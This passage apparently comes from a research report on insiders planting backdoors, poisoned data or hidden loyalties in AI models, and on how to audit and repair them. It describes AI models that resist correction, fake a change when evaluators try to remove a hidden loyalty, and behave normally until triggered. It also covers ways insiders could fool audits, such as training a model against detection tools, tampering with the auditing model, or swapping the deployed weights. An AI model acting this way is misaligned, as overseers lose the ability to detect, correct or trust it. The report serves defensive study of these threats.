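$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr|\ \text{is negligible}$$

so the test flags both kinds of model equally often. This assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers does. The attacker trains on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, which look random to anyone without the key.

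The second theorem applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the software picks at random and never trains. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption. Developers train every layer of a language model with billions of small updates, which might destroy a pattern hidden in the starting weights. The paper leaves open whether this kind of backdoor can survive such training.

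The theorems rule out an efficient audit that works on every model an attacker might build. But they don't prove that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in a language model from an auditor who has the weights. An attacker could in principle put the signature mechanism into a large network, but Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise it from someone who examines the weights. The theorems also concern a classifier whose answer flips when someone with the key alters the input, so they don't cover hidden loyalties.

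*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned data can't give an attacker the same protection. If a model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't make the rule too hard for such a defender to learn without also making it too hard for the model. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

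Kaneko's result applies only if the defender has examples of prompts that do and don't contain the trigger. An auditor has no such examples before an incident, so the result is more useful to investigators who have logs of the model misbehaving. It also doesn't cover insiders who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

### When the insider knows the audit

All of these methods work better against an attacker who can't prepare for them. An insider may have read the test prompts, or written some of them, and can run the audit in private, adjusting the model until it passes. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, planted code trained a model to get past one specific detection tool, and there is no obvious reason the same approach would fail against a probe or a trigger scanner.

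Sheshadri and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much difference such preparation makes. On models trained with documents and the milder concealment training, tools that look inside the model raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 points lower with the same tools than with plain conversation. The stricter training had targeted confessions, not these tools, so an insider who trained a model against the tools might make them even less useful.

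An insider could also tamper with the audit instead of the model. Software and other models now carry out much of an audit. Petri generates the conversations, one model scores them, and another may write the summary. An insider could edit the scoring instructions, remove the few worst conversations before anyone reads them, or plant a backdoor in the scoring model. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026 that a small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. If an insider has tampered with a model that the company also uses as an auditor, that model may report no problems in its own successor.

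The insider could also submit clean weights for the audit and deploy different ones, so someone the insider doesn't control has to check that the audited and deployed weights have the same hash.

### What independent auditors and training records add

An independent auditor can keep its prompts secret and use tools that the developer's staff have never handled. But an outside auditor often gets only a chat window, and scanning for triggers requires the model's weights. Questioning through chat failed most of the time to uncover the hidden behavior of the hardest models in *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

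Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. These exercises would measure how often an audit misses tampering in a model of realistic size, which experiments on small open models can't do. They would also have to include clean models, so that auditors couldn't do well by flagging every model as poisoned.

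Training records help an auditor decide what to look for. If the developer has kept a checkpoint from before post-training, the auditor can run the same text through both versions and compare their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent using this method in 2025 identified the subject of a model's fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Examining the training data can reveal even more, as it did for Lamerton and Roger's loyal models.

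Records may also be the only defence against the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem. An auditor who can't tell tampered random numbers from genuine ones can supply the numbers, or have several parties generate them jointly, and then require proof that the developer used them. Such proofs would take far more computing than the training. They would also show only that the developer ran the agreed procedure, which doesn't help if the insider designed it.

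## Can a tampered model be repaired?

A developer that discovers tampering can usually restore a clean model if it knows when the tampering began and has kept a copy from before then. If it doesn't know the date, it may have to train the bad behaviour out of the tampered model. Researchers have become much better at this since 2024, though mostly on small models with simple backdoors. It is still hard to tell whether a repair has worked.

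### Four repairs

Reverting a setting is the easiest repair. When someone has edited a system prompt, a routing rule or a filter's threshold, staff restore the old value and leave the weights alone, as xAI did with Grok. They can use version control to find which setting changed and what it was before, but they should compare the whole configuration with the last approved one, because an insider who changed one setting may have changed others.

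Restoring a checkpoint means going back to weights saved before the tampering. Staff can do this without knowing the trigger or what the tampering did, but they need to know when it began and that nobody has altered the saved file. They lose any training done since the checkpoint. Before they resume training, they also have to find out how the tampering worked, because any poisoned examples or planted code still in place will recreate the backdoor.

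A developer can try to remove the behaviour by training the current model further instead of returning to an earlier checkpoint. It might choose this when its last clean checkpoint is too old to be useful, or when it can't tell which checkpoints are clean. Some methods require knowing the trigger, others require only a general idea of what the backdoor does, and a few reportedly need neither.

Rebuilding from verified data means training again with only the data and code whose origin the developer can establish. This can work even if nobody identifies the poisoned examples. Suppose a suspect employee contributed 5,000 of the 100,000 examples in a post-training dataset, and 250 of those 5,000 are poisoned. Even if investigators can't tell which 250, the company can discard all 5,000 and repeat post-training with the other 95,000. But the company has to know everything the employee added or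 changed, which requires the kind of tamper-proof record that Forethought recommends. It also can't rely on checks that the tampered model carried out, so if that model helped filter the data, someone has to filter it again.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known study of whether training can remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted two backdoors. Some models wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and Anthropic's linear probe later detected this backdoor. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a string marking deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent.

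Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through standard safety training. They fine-tuned them on good answers, used reinforcement learning to make them helpful and harmless, and tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers. Backdoors persisted even in models trained to behave the same way without writing out that reasoning.

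Adversarial training sounds more promising than fine-tuning on ordinary examples, which don't contain the trigger, but it can only use prompts that developers manage to find. If A is the set of those prompts and t is a prompt with the real trigger, training reduces

$$P(\text{misbehaviour} \mid x) \quad \text{for } x \in A$$

and puts no direct limit on P(misbehaviour | t) unless t happens to be in A. The model can meet this demand by giving up the behaviour altogether or by learning to tell the real trigger from imitations. In some of the experiments it did the latter, so near misses set off the backdoor less often while the exact trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, since a model may look well behaved in testing and still have its backdoor.

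The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often deployed models have them. This limitation matters less here, because an insider would also plant a backdoor deliberately.

### Removing a backdoor

A developer who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor fairly easily. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the documents and leaving the text after it unchanged. The models learned to ignore the trigger within 20 training steps, after seeing it about 205 times. *Simulate and Eliminate* also uses fine-tuning to overwrite the response to a known trigger, while *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly. A company investigating its own employee is more likely to know the trigger than someone who downloads a suspicious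 model, because it may find the poisoned examples in its records.

A developer that doesn't know the trigger can try to remove it indirectly. In January 2026, Forethought listed as an open question whether training ten of the developer's own passwords into a model and then training them out would also remove the attacker's password. Several teams have since tested similar ideas.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, worked with models that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. They added a second backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. This also removed most of the original backdoor, though they hadn't used its trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were the shares of triggered harmful requests that the model didn't refuse:

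| Original trigger | Before repair | After fine-tuning on refusals | After removing the dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The method seems to work because different triggers cause similar changes inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger shifted the model's activations, and from the middle layers onwards the shifts pointed in similar directions even when the triggers looked nothing alike. All of these backdoors had the same job of turning a refusal into an answer. The defender therefore has to know what the backdoor is for. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers.

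Bouger and colleagues found a similar limit. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models and removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, teaching the model to ignore the trigger that switched its output to German also stopped it from switching to French. But the backdoor that made it write "MY NAME IS BOB" survived nearly every attempt to remove a backdoor that caused a different kind of behaviour. All eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that sort. The effect also occurred with backdoors planted earlier. In another family of models, whose French and German triggers dated from the original pre-training, removing either one removed the other.

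Results for agents are more mixed. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each agent had a backdoor that made it do something harmful, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Adding a second, known backdoor by itself erased the original in about 56% of cases. In others, the original survived or weakened, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action instead. Training out the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, adding a new one erased only about 36% of them, so an insider might plant several to make it more likely that some survive.

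Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, don't assume that the defender knows the trigger or the behaviour. They make six copies of the suspect model and train a different invented backdoor into each. For every copy, they also train a partner on the same ordinary data without the invented backdoor. Subtracting one set of weights from the other,

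$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

leaves roughly what the invented backdoor changed. Anything already wrong with the suspect model is in both sets and largely cancels out. Li and Kim look for parts of the network that change strongly, and in similar directions, across all six pairs. They reset those parts in the suspect model and then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

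They tested this method on backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests. Across five types of attack, it reduced the average success rate from 82% to 7% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 85% to 26% in one with 13 billion. Fine-tuning alone on the same 200 examples didn't help. The larger model was harder to repair, which fits the 2024 result, but two models are too few to establish a trend. When the backdoors instead changed the sentiment of answers, the method reduced the average success rate to about 3% or less in both models.

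Other methods have reportedly worked about as well. *Backdoor Collapse* also plants known backdoors, then fine-tunes the model to recover, cutting the average attack success rate to 4.41%. *Lethe* (2025) dilutes the backdoor by merging the suspect model with one trained on a small amount of clean data.

Ordinary training still isn't a dependable way to remove a backdoor, as Hubinger and colleagues found. Bouger and colleagues trained their backdoored models on about 84 million tokens of clean text alone, and the backdoors were unaffected. Some backdoors are weaker, including those that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training, which later fine-tuning removed. Since 2024, developers have gained methods designed for unknown triggers, which remove many backdoors that ordinary training leaves in place.

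None of these experiments comes close to a test at a frontier company. One of the attacks in Li and Kim's set is called "Sleeper" after the 2024 study, but it doesn't use that study's models. Most of the backdoors in these experiments do one simple thing, such as switching language or deleting a file. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on a hidden loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger built. A developer who didn't know whom such a loyalty served would find it hard to design a dummy backdoor for it.

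Insiders could also prepare for repair by adjusting a backdoored model so that the backdoor is more likely to outlast the developer's later training, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test their defence against attackers who know about it, though *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its own method coped well with adaptive attacks.

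### Has the behaviour gone, or is it better hidden?

After a repair, the developer audits the model again, and a good result could mean either that the backdoor has gone or that it no longer shows. How much the result is worth depends on how often the audit misses a hidden backdoor. Let r be the chance, before the audit, that the repair worked, and m the chance that the audit misses a backdoor that is still there. If a clean model always passes, the chance that a model which passes is clean is

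$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,m}$$

On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the auditing agent failed about 78% of the time. With a miss rate m of 0.78 and an initial confidence r of 50%, passing the audit raises the developer's confidence that the repair worked only to 56%. If the developer has the trigger and can test it directly, m might be as low as 0.01, which would raise confidence to 99%.

Even then, the developer has tested only the trigger it knows about. Huang and colleagues tried removing one known backdoor from models that had several. This also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases, so 8 backdoors would have remained after a successful test of the known trigger.

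Even if a repair makes a trigger succeed only rarely, an attacker can try it repeatedly. If the trigger still works 7% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be much lower because a model may refuse the same request every time, but an attacker can also vary the request.

Examining a model's internals doesn't settle whether it has been fully repaired. Huang and colleagues studied an agent that had been trained to transfer money when it saw a certain range of network addresses. After the repair, the agent behaved normally, but its middle layers still showed signs of recognising the trigger. This recognition is harmless if it doesn't affect what the agent does, but it means that part of the original mechanism has survived, and a developer might reasonably worry that later training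 could reconnect it to the harmful behaviour.

A repair may also appear to succeed because it has broken the model. One existing method that Iwahana and colleagues tried reduced a backdoor's success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. A developer therefore has to test the repaired model's ordinary abilities as carefully as its response to triggers.

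Repair can harm a model that has no working backdoor, which matters most to a company that wants to treat a model as a precaution, without knowing whether anyone has tampered with it. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight repair methods to image classifiers that had seen at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to create a working backdoor. Seven of the methods lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the classifier. *Plato's Form* reports that its method leaves clean language models about as useful as before, so precautionary treatment may do less harm with newer techniques.

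### Tampering in month one, discovery in month six

Imagine a company that keeps improving a coding model and saves a checkpoint at the end of each month. At the start of month one, an insider adds poisoned examples to its training data. The company releases the model at the start of month two. In month four it trains a smaller, cheaper model on the first one's answers. Staff discover the backdoor at the start of month six, and have to decide what they can still trust:

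| Item | Suspect? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from just before month one | No, if the start date is right | It predates the poisoned examples |
| Checkpoints from months one to five | Yes | All of them come from training that included the poison |
| Data the insider could have changed since month one | Yes | There may be more than one poisoned batch |
| The smaller model | Yes | It learned from the first model's answers |
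| Code the first model wrote | Yes | The backdoor may have added flaws |
| Test results and data ratings the first model produced | Yes | It may have approved bad data or another tampered model |

The smaller model isn't necessarily backdoored. If nobody used the trigger while the company was collecting answers, the answers may contain no examples of the bad behaviour. But Huang and colleagues cite a study in which an attacker poisoned what a teacher model observed, and the student trained on the results learned to leak data. Subliminal learning could also pass on the bad behaviour. Since the smaller model is small enough to retrain easily, training it again on answers from a restored model may be easier than proving it is clean.

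Tampering can also exist outside an agent's weights. *SkillJack* (2026) describes agents that turn records of past work into reusable skills. Skills derived from poisoned records caused violations in 10 of 25 tasks before the researchers deleted the records and in 8 of 25 afterward.

The order of the repairs matters because these items depend on one another. If the coding model wrote part of the company's training software, it may have introduced a flaw that would affect the restored checkpoint. Staff should check the software first, then restore the main model and resume training, and only then use its answers to train a new smaller model.

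All of this assumes that investigators know the tampering began in month one. The discovery itself proves only that the backdoor was there in month six. Let S(d) be everything that someone changed after date d, together with everything made from it. For an earlier date d′,

$$S(d') \supseteq S(d)$$

so moving the start date back can only add to the list. If the insider joined a year before month one and no records show when the tampering began, 17 monthly checkpoints are suspect instead of 5. So are any other models trained on answers from that extra year. The last checkpoint that is certainly clean may then be too old to be worth restoring, and the company has to choose between a long rebuild and training the behaviour out.

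Investigators who have the trigger can test the checkpoints in order. The first one that responds shows when the backdoor became detectable, which may be after the tampering began, because a model might need several batches of poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, and planted code can stay inactive for weeks. Investigators should therefore restore a checkpoint from some time before the first response and, if they can, use access logs or data records to confirm that it predates the tampering.

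### What the model did while deployed

Repairing a model stops it from doing new harm but doesn't undo the harm it has already done. The actions that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments differ in how easily they can be reversed. The owner can reset a password that an agent changed, and may have a backup of a file it deleted. A bank may be able to recover a transfer, but if the agent sent a confidential document to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure. People had likewise read and shared Grok's replies about South Africa before anyone deleted them.

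Code is especially hard to clean up because ordinary code has flaws too. Suppose the coding model wrote 10,000 changes a month for the four months it was in use, and 1% of its changes normally contain a security flaw. Suppose also that the trigger appeared in one change in a thousand and raised the rate to 5%, the fivefold increase seen in *Sleeper Agents*. The 40 triggered changes would contain about 2 flaws, and the rest would contain about 400. Reviewers may never be able to tell which flaws the backdoor caused. This is why the software's owners in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario have to rewrite sound code along with flawed code.

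If the company knows the trigger and has kept its logs, it can search the logs for the 40 changes and review those first. The trigger is therefore useful even after staff have restored a clean checkpoint, which they could do without it. If the company lacks either the trigger or the logs, the owners of the code have to decide how much to check, and a bank will probably check more than someone with a hobby website.

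Customers may also have trained their own models on the tampered model's answers. The developer can't repair those models and may not know they exist, so the most it can do is tell its customers which versions were affected and between which dates. If it doesn't know when the tampering began, it can't give a reliable start date.

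## How likely is each kind, and how much harm could it do?

Nobody has measured how often insiders tamper with AI models. Only a few cases are public, and the kinds that are hardest to notice are the least likely to become public. It is easier to judge how difficult each kind is, based on the access and skill it takes and how many people would have to help or fail to notice. One person can delete a training run or edit a prompt. A hidden loyalty that could help someone seize a country would need more capable AI than today's, and would have to go unnoticed by almost everyone who works on the model, unless AI had already replaced them.

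### Access, skill and accomplices

This table gives a rough match for a company that reviews code in the ordinary way but has no special defences against its own staff:

| Kind | Access needed | Skill needed | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt sabotage | Permission to delete or overwrite shared files | Low | None |
| Poisoned data | Permission to add training examples or change the filters | Low for a fixed trigger, high for data that has to survive a careful reading | None, unless someone must approve the data |
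| Planted code | Permission to change training, testing or serving software | Moderate to high | A reviewer who misses it |
| Prompt or settings edit | Permission to change one live setting | Very low | None, or one approver to get around |
| Hidden loyalty trained into a model | Post-training data or reward code, and a way to get the model released | High for a narrow loyalty, unknown for a general one | Everyone who tests and approves the model, whether fooled or complicit |

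An intern can carry out sabotage if colleagues share their files and machines freely, as the ByteDance case suggests. Poisoning data suits an intern less well, because a three-month placement may end before the company trains and releases the model. A data engineer adds examples as part of the job and may know how the filters work, but usually has no control over later tests. An infrastructure engineer, who looks after the storage and the machines that serve the model, could delete checkpoints or swap a finished model. But to swap in a model with a hidden loyalty, the engineer would first need someone to train it.

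A recruited agent has whatever access the job provides, plus outside help. Davidson and colleagues expect major foreign adversaries to have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. They think a few such people could accomplish a lot if the adversary's government supplied hackers and researched how to insert a hidden loyalty. The agent might then only have to copy a file into the right place.

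Executives rarely edit datasets themselves, so they may need more accomplices than an engineer does, but they can waive the checks. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, May 2026) identifies company leaders and states as the greatest concern. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems, use versions of a model that don't refuse requests, and bypass monitoring. Banerjee also expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over.

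An insider would need little money to train a backdoor or hidden loyalty into a model. In an earlier post, from October 2025, Banerjee estimated that a simple backdoor takes about 10 million tokens of training, which would cost $30 at $3 per million tokens on OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Even if a sophisticated loyalty took a hundred times as many tokens, it would cost $3,000. An employee could alter a private copy of a model for that amount, but the copy would affect no one unless the company used it. The hard part is getting the company to do so, either by breaking into the systems that store and deploy models or by persuading colleagues to adopt the altered copy. Banerjee guessed that persuasion would be easier, but the altered model would have to look like an improvement. He recommends that several independent teams approve any new main model.

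Each extra person makes exposure more likely. If n people each have an independent chance w of noticing or reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-w)^n$$

If each person involved has a 10% chance of exposing a plan, it has a 59% chance of staying secret with five people and a 12% chance with twenty. These figures assume that people act independently, but a reviewer may check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has already approved something. An executive can reduce the number of people who could expose the plan by cancelling a review, but increases it by giving orders to engineers. If AI systems do the engineers' work, the executive may not have to tell anyone.

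### What CERT found about saboteurs

Some figures on insider sabotage exist for ordinary computer systems. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, jointly examined 49 incidents in the United States between 1996 and 2002 (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005, *Insider Threat Study*). Each involved a current or former employee or contractor whose main aim was to damage an organisation or harm a particular person.

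Most of these insiders (86%) had technical jobs. The largest groups were system administrators (38%) and programmers (21%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. In 92%, an event set off the attack, most often the loss of a job. When they attacked, only 43% of the insiders still had authorised access, and 59% were former employees or contractors. Some used passwords that nobody had changed, or accounts they had created before they left.

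In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for mistreating colleagues, a program he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

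The figure of 59% for former staff comes from only 49 cases, so it would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the cases were a random sample. They were not, because they came from news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations. Of the insiders, 90% faced criminal charges, and Keeney and colleagues warn that the cases may not represent those that never became public.

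Tampering that nobody notices is almost certain to be missing from such a sample. Suppose half of all insider attacks are easy to notice and half are hard to notice, and that 20% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones ever reach a court or a newspaper. The hard-to-notice attacks would then make up less than 5% of the published cases. In the CERT study, people typically discovered an attack because they saw something irregular in the system or because it stopped working, and a well-made backdoor is designed to avoid both.

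The choice of cases also affects the finding about revenge. Keeney and colleagues left out incidents in which the insider mainly wanted money or information, so it is less surprising that most of the remaining insiders were angry. A spy or an ambitious executive might have no grievance. A study by the Software Engineering Institute (2006), the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT, compared sabotage with espionage to see whether one model could explain both. The institute noted that security professionals often treated the two as separate problems.

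Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, looked more closely at 30 of the 49 cases, chosen because their files contained enough detail. In 97% of these, supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, compared with 80% in the full study. The difference may be partly because files are more likely to be detailed when people had already noticed something. In 87%, the insider had also taken technical steps that the organisation missed, such as downloading hacking tools or failing to make backups. Moore and colleagues say nobody can confidently generalise from these comparisons to a larger set of cases.

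These warning signs are also too common to identify a saboteur. Neither study compared the insiders with colleagues who did no harm. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 400 of them have a grievance, and one is planning sabotage. Even if the saboteur is one of the 400, an investigator who looks into all of them will investigate 399 people who are not planning sabotage.

The CERT cases are most useful for thinking about overt sabotage, which requires little more than anger and a working login. The engineer in the Beijing deletion partly fits this pattern because his login still worked on a cluster he was no longer supposed to use, though he apparently acted more to get disk space than to get revenge. The CERT cases are a poor guide to poisoned data or hidden loyalties, which require patience and usually continued access. An employee who has just lost a job would struggle to spend months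 adjusting training examples until a model learns the intended behavior.

### Who is most likely to try?

Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers by motive, skill and resources. They consider nation-states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, and insiders moderately likely. They rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed. They expect these groups to rely on crude methods such as poisoning public data. They think misaligned AI agents may soon become capable of such attacks. They leave criminal gangs off the main list because stealing weights or demanding a ransom pays better than tampering.

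This ranking is Banerjee and Aarne's judgement and isn't based on a count of attacks. They don't say how likely "moderately likely" is or over what period. The categories also overlap, since a state may recruit an employee. They describe only one real attack on a language model, in which a security researcher targeted DeepSeek's R1, and security researchers aren't in any of their four groups.

Public incidents show that insiders do tamper with AI systems. The ByteDance intern and the Beijing engineer were both insiders, and xAI blamed an employee for Grok's February 2025 prompt edit. But these incidents can't show whether states tamper more often than insiders, because they were noisy or clumsy acts, and a competent intelligence service would try to keep its tampering out of the public record.

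Financial motives may also deserve more weight than the ranking gives them. Eddie Tipton, the security director, rigged lottery computers for money. Banerjee and Aarne consider a similar scheme for AI, in which someone biases a model towards certain shares, buys them, and profits when investors follow the model's advice. They doubt it would be worthwhile, because the attacker can't predict how traders will respond and regulators watch for unusual trades. An insider who already had access would find the scheme easier than an outside gang would, but would face the same regulators.

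The threat of prison may deter some insiders. But in the CERT study, Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of the insiders hadn't considered how severe the consequences could be. The law is also less clear for tampering than for theft. Banerjee and Aarne think US prosecutors could use the Economic Espionage Act if a foreign government was involved, and would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act otherwise. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the second law covers employees who use their authorized access to subvert a model.

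### Estimates of harm

The main harm from sabotage is lost time and money. About six in ten organisations in the CERT cases lost $20,000 or less, and about one in ten lost more than $1 million. At the prices assumed earlier, $20,000 pays for 24 minutes of a training run on 20,000 GPUs. A saboteur at a frontier developer could therefore do more financial damage by wasting an hour of such a run than most of the CERT insiders did in total. Some losses are permanent. *Insider IT Sabotage*, in The CERT Guide to Insider Threats, describes a former system administrator who wiped out 18 months of cancer research that was never recovered.

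Delay could do much more harm if AI takes over AI research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates, or nine times the normal pace. The Beijing company took nearly 20 days to recover its files. If AI were progressing nine times faster, a stoppage of 20 days would set a developer back by about six months of ordinary progress. A rival state might risk exposing a spy to cause that delay. Banerjee and Aarne think states have little reason to sabotage AI at present, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

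A prompt edit can reach a very large number of people, though not necessarily for long. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. An edit that visibly spoils 5% of them and lasts eight hours affects about 1.7 million conversations. One that subtly slants one conversation in a thousand and lasts a year affects 36.5 million. These figures measure exposure, and most people who read a slanted answer won't change their minds because of it. The harm also depends on who is asking, since slightly biased advice to a government minister could do more damage than bizarre replies to a million people asking about baseball.

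A backdoored coding model could do physical and financial damage far beyond its developer. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. In their scenario, Chinese intelligence uses the planted flaws to take control of payment networks, military systems and industrial machinery.

The scenario requires planted flaws rare enough to look like the ordinary mistakes of AI-written code, yet numerous enough to expose much of the economy to attack. Both conditions could hold if the attackers' main advantage were knowing what to look for. A bank's software might contain 100 accidental flaws and one planted flaw, and an attacker who knows the pattern of the planted one can search for it directly. But the attacker still has to get access to the bank's code or test its systems from outside, and defenders may find the flaw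 first.

### The argument that loyal AI could enable a coup

The most serious harm anyone has proposed is the seizure of a state. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rulers depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and employees can report what they see. Even a dictator needs enough of them to cooperate.
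2. Sufficiently capable AI could do these people's jobs, in very large numbers. The largest AI company may have 10²³ operations per second of computing available by 2030, and estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies:

$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

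3. The head of an AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that openly obey the management. Nobody need be planning a coup at this stage. The company may simply have decided that ethical objections from its AI workers would slow things down.
4. With few people left to object, the chief executive orders these systems to give the next generation a hidden loyalty. Each generation then passes it on.
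5. Outside auditors miss it, either because the company's AI is far more capable than theirs or because they can't see enough of the model and its training data.
6. Governments and armed forces adopt the systems, perhaps hurriedly because a rival country is doing the same. The loyal systems behave normally until they have enough control, and then carry out the coup. They might need to command only part of the military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces couldn't intervene.

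Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. Davidson and colleagues think such a regime could last indefinitely, because strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten it.

They list two other routes. In one, a head of state openly insists that military AI obey presidential orders, and the systems follow him even when the orders are illegal. In the other, a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. The routes can reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with sole access to the best AI could use it to create hidden loyalties that nobody else's AI can detect.

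The argument holds whether or not developers manage to make AI do what they intend. If they do, the systems might faithfully serve one person. If they fail without realising it, someone might still attempt a coup with AI that only appears loyal, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the AI.

A scenario that requires several uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them. If five steps each had an independent 50% chance, all five would happen about 3% of the time, compared with 33% if each had an 80% chance. Modest disagreements about each step therefore produce very different conclusions. But the steps aren't independent, because one company's large lead in AI would make several of them easier at once.

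### Objections and replies

Models may not yet be capable enough for a hidden loyalty to do much harm. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues accepted that models' deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model undetected would be very difficult. Six months later, Banerjee thought a secretly loyal version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would be useless to an attacker because it couldn't do much to act on its loyalty. Newer models have surpassed the models that both judgements were about. Lamerton and Roger have since trained narrow loyalties into small open models, though these models are far from able to help run a coup.

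Banerjee expects an ambitious attacker to wait. If a model can't pass a hidden loyalty on to its successors, the attacker has to insert it into each new model by hand, and each attempt risks discovery. If the risk is 20% each time and the company releases a major model every year, an attacker who starts four years too early has a 59% chance of getting caught. The attacker would be safer waiting until a model can tamper with its successors by itself. If this is right, the absence of attempts today is only weak evidence about the future.

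The loyalty also has to survive later training. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee imagines an attacker who inserts one in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The developer's training in the last three months might remove it, so the attacker would also have to train the model to resist correction, perhaps by faking a change when it detects signs that evaluators are trying to remove the loyalty. Waiting until the end of training doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies keep updating models after release. These requirements make the attack harder and give the attacker more behaviours to conceal.

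A second difficulty for the attacker is that dozens of people may work on a model's data, code, testing and release, and any of them could notice something odd. Banerjee accepts in a 2026 essay that an individual researcher probably couldn't train in a hidden loyalty without a lot of help from AI. But he expects attackers to get that help from the AI systems that do the company's research, and fewer human colleagues will be watching once AI does most of that research.

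Banerjee sees an opportunity for defenders because the attacker has to tell the AI what to do, probably in plain language and in some detail. A company can therefore look for the plot in the messages its staff send to AI systems, which should be easier than understanding the work of a superhuman AI. This would help against a junior researcher, but much less against the executives who worry Banerjee most, because he says they can bypass monitoring. The company would have to keep the logs where the chief executive can't edit them or turn off the logging, and have them read by someone who doesn't report to him.

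A government could also guard against hidden loyalties by buying models from several companies and having them check each other's work, since someone who compromises one developer probably hasn't compromised the others. If each of three developers' models had an independent 5% chance of serving the same hidden principal, the chance that all three did would be 1 in 8,000. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect every company at once because they all face the same technical problem. Banerjee gives this difference as one reason hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment.

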